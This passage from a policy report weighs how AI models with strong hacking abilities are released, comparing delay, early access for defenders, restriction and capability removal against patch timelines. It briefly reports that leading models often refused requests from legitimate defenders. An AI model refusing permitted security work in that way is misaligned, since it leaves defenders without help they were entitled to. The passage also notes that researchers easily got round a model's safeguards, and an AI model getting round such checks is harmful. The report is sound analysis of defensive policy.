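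His website is a poor example for most organisations, however. It is a simple site with one owner, who could approve every change himself and would have lost little if a page had stopped working for an afternoon. A hospital needs approval from equipment makers and can't switch its systems off while an agent experiments. Murphy and Stone add that most of the code now in use already exists, and that models in 2025 struggled more with reworking old code than with writing new code. Models have improved a lot since then, but organisations still have to test and install the changes.

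Open-weight models take roughly half a year, on current estimates, to match each jump in the closed models' abilities, so an organisation that needs a year to modernise will never finish in time. Uren (2026) reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

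Nearly all the parties have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap open-weight alternatives threaten that business. Lawfare repeats a claim, made to Axios by one anonymous source, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the US administration every few months to ban open-weight models. On the other side, Z.ai sells services based on GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American ones. AISI is an exception because it has no product to sell. Statements and actions deserve most weight when they go against a party's interests, as when Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic accepted that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3, or when Z.ai postponed its own release.

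### What delay, early access and restriction have achieved

Developers have tried several ways of releasing a model so that defenders benefit first. Their success depends largely on how long defenders need:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 to the publication of its weights | 14 days |
| From the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights | 143 days |
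| Time that finders usually allow for a fix before publishing details | 90 days |
| Median time to resolve a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | 43 days |
| Equifax's delay in fixing the flaw behind its 2017 breach | About 5 months |

Baptista and Chen report that before Z.ai published the weights, it planned to give a small group of launch partners access first and to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. It also announced Open Source Shield, a scheme to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

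The delay may matter as a precedent, but there is little evidence that it worked as protection. Anthropic's researchers easily got round the strengthened safeguards, and verification cannot control what people do with a downloaded copy. Z.ai has not published how many flaws its partners fixed during the two weeks. Even if every fix had been ready on the day of the announcement, only a third of British businesses have a policy that would have required them to install the fixes before the weights came out. CAISI's assessment appeared nearly three weeks after the weights, too late to inform the decision to publish them.

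Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start of 143 days. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious users had a similar model. That is a real achievement, but it left little time for repairs. If a maintainer used the full 90 days and an organisation then took 43 days to install the fix, defenders would have had ten days to find and confirm the flaw. Many fixes take less time, but for most of the flaws Anthropic had reported, the head start ended before a fix was known to exist. Only about 12% had a known patch by early November.

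More time would help only if people used it to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, says developers fixed about 97% of its findings within its deadline, including any extension. That suggests well-staffed companies can meet such a deadline. Another month of early access would be much less useful to an overloaded volunteer or an organisation that doesn't install finished updates.

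Early access also helps only if defenders use it to find the flaws that attackers will later find. Withers asks whether stronger models catch everything that weaker ones do, since a weaker model with unusual strengths could still surprise defenders who had used the best one. Galea Curmi and Wilde's audit suggests that it could, because even the strongest models missed flaws that others caught. A head start therefore leaves attackers fewer flaws but doesn't remove them all. It also does little about exposed keys and outdated systems, which played a large part in this autumn's attacks.

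Restricting a model indefinitely avoids the deadline for that model but not for its competitors. Anthropic still limits access to Mythos, but within five months GLM-5.3 roughly matched the original Mythos Preview at building exploits. Lawfare doubts that limiting such models to a government-approved group for 90 days achieves much. Restriction can still keep the strongest models from attackers for a while. For instance, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Nobody has measured how many attacks such decisions prevented.

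The harm from access restrictions is easier to see. Axios reports in the same article that the leading models had often been refusing requests from many defenders. In June, the US government's export controls on Fable and Mythos cut off defenders who had done nothing wrong. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says the order followed a warning from Amazon to White House officials, and argues that access restrictions need scrutiny if governments can also use them as political leverage over companies.

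A developer could instead try to publish a model without its most dangerous skills. Thinking Machines is investigating whether this is possible and calls it an open research question. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro and only partly succeeded, since the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes that defenders build agents that are as good at hacking as the attackers' agents, but keep them private and run them only in audited test networks. Defenders would share the findings and use them to train separate models for defence. This could give small organisations some of the benefit without giving attackers the hacking agents. But it remains a proposal, and a model trained to recognise and repair thousands of flaws would also be useful for finding them.

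Better data would make these choices less speculative. Lawfare suggests tracking how many unknown flaws each new model uncovers, how serious they are and whether vendors fix them. Researchers could also compare intrusions before and after a model's weights are released, both at organisations that update their software quickly and at similar ones that do not. If break-ins rose mainly at the slow organisations after the release, that would be the first direct sign that they were bearing the harm from it. Insurers and incident-response firms probably already hold much of the necessary information, but they would have to agree to pool it.
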